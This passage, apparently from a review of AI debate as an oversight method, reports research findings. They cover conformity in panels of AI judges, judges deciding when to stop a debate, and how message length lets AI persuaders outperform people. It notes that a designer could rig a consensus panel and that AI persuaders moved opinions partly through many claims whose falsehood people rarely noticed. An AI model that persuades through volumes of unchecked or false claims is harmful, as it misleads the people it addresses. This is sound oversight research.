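In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25.1% of judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the researchers required the panel to agree, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. Carro and colleagues call this conformity. Discussion without a required consensus left accuracy almost unchanged, at 50.0%. Required consensus lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%, but the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong, which may explain part of the drop.

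Better arguments from the others don't explain why judges gave way. Among the copies of Claude, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong adopted the right one. In panels of mixed models, whose prompts also gave each judge a different demographic profile, minority judges who were wrong switched more often.

| Panel | True belief, gave up the right answer | False belief, adopted the right answer |
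|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The reversal in the table is statistically significant only for seven-judge panels. The researchers changed the models and the demographic profiles together, so they can't tell which change helped. The false beliefs also took hold least well in the mixed panels, so those judges may have had less to correct.

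Following the majority can help a judge on a real panel. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. When they split two to one, the majority is right 60% of the time, so the third judge should switch. In this experiment, though, the researchers chose which belief the majority held, and every debate went once to a panel whose majority held the true belief and once to a panel whose majority held a false one. The majority's belief was therefore no guide to the truth, and following it couldn't help on average.

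The risk is greatest for a panel made of copies of one model, because the copies tend to share mistakes. A designer who wants a particular verdict could pick a model that leans that way and require consensus, which would override the few copies that disagree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that panels of AI judges usually judge better than single judges, but that debate among the judges often makes their judgments worse.

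In another version, 105 people each discussed a debate with two AI judges, one given a true belief and the other a false one. The people were right 50.5% of the time at first, 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The models given a true belief were right 83.7% of the time at first and 98.8% after the debate, then fell to 88.4% after the discussion. The conformity figures cover only models, so they don't show whether people in a minority conform less often than models do.

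### When the judge decides when to stop

In the experiments above, the researchers decided when the debate ended. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave that decision to the judge. Before each new round, the judge stated how likely each answer was and chose either to stop or to pay a small penalty for another round. The judge's score at the end was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge had chosen to continue. The best possible score is 0, and a judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. The score didn't affect pay, but the researchers ranked the judges by their averages.

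Logarithmic scoring rewards judges for reporting their true confidence. A judge who is 70% sure and says so can expect a score of about −0.88. If the same judge claims to be 90% sure, the expected score falls to −1.10 because the penalty for being confidently wrong is so large.

The penalty for extra rounds was low, at 0.05 per round. A judge who is 80% sure can expect a score of −0.72 by stopping, and one who is 90% sure can expect −0.47. A round that takes the judge from 80% to 90% therefore raises the expected score by about 0.25, five times the penalty. Only a judge who is at least 99.5% sure should always stop, because even complete certainty would add less than 0.05. With a penalty of 0.25, many judges would stop after the opening statements. A designer can therefore shorten debates by raising the penalty, even when the judge decides when to stop.

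Debates between people averaged 2.7 rounds and led to 84% accuracy, while consultancies with people averaged 4.0 rounds and led to 74%. Each round of debate gave the judge an average of 0.09 bits of information, measured on the same scale as the score. Each round of consultancy gave only 0.01, less than the 0.05 deducted from the score per round. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate was no longer more accurate, at 78% against 80% for consultancy.

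Judges made about two dozen mistakes in the debates between people. In a quarter of these mistakes, the judge stopped after one round. Both sides wrote their opening statements at the same time, so neither had answered the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped right after changing sides, before anyone could challenge the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations.

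Overconfidence may explain some of these early stops. Judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time. A judge who is right 95% of the time could gain at most 0.29 from complete certainty, compared with 0.53 for one who is right 88% of the time. Overconfident judges therefore underestimate the value of another round.

An AI judge with the power to end a debate might use it differently than a human judge would. Khan and colleagues compared the confidence of people and GPT-4-Turbo on the same transcripts and found that people were underconfident and GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. In the 2026 study, one group of Gemma judges that started with true beliefs kept a confidence of about 94 out of 100 while their accuracy fell from 61.5% to 28.4%. A rule that ended the debate once the judge was 90% sure would have ended these debates immediately. With cautious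 human judges, the same rule would allow a longer debate.

### Limits on words and time

A round limit doesn't fix how much each side can say. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much the amount said matters when one side tries to persuade a person. AI models and people tried to change strangers' views on ten UK policy questions in text conversations. The experiments included laypeople, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

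The human debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and came almost instantly.

Forty-three debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI, reviewed how much each of their conversations had changed opinions, and looked up what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement that could be chance. They still trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points, but they tied with an AI limited to about the same message length and writing time as theirs.

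The restriction barely changed the length of the AI's conversations, which averaged 6.4 turns with it and 6.5 without, but it reduced an effect of roughly 14 points by about 4. The difference probably came from the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted how much opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants rarely noticed when claims were false.

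The researchers restricted message length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages may give people less chance to think of objections. Giving a judge more time to read each message could therefore help even without more rounds.

A delay before the verdict might also help, because the persuasive effect of an exchange is probably strongest right after it ends. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

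These conversations had one persuader and no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate, and the policy questions had no correct answers. In a debate, both sides would get the same word allowance, so the effects of the extra words might cancel out, though perhaps only partly, because a false claim can take one sentence to make and several to refute. A tight word limit would then favour the side making the false claim, just as a short round limit favours the side with less to prove, while a loose limit would let the side making false claims make more of them than the opponent has room to answer.

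AI judges can read long messages without getting tired, but length sways them too. When Khan and colleagues tested arguments of about 100, 200 and 300 words with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the longer ones won more often. In the 2026 debates, three turns of at most 100 words from each side came to about 600 words. If each side had written as much per turn as the unrestricted AI in the persuasion study, the judge would have read almost 1,800 words over the same three rounds.
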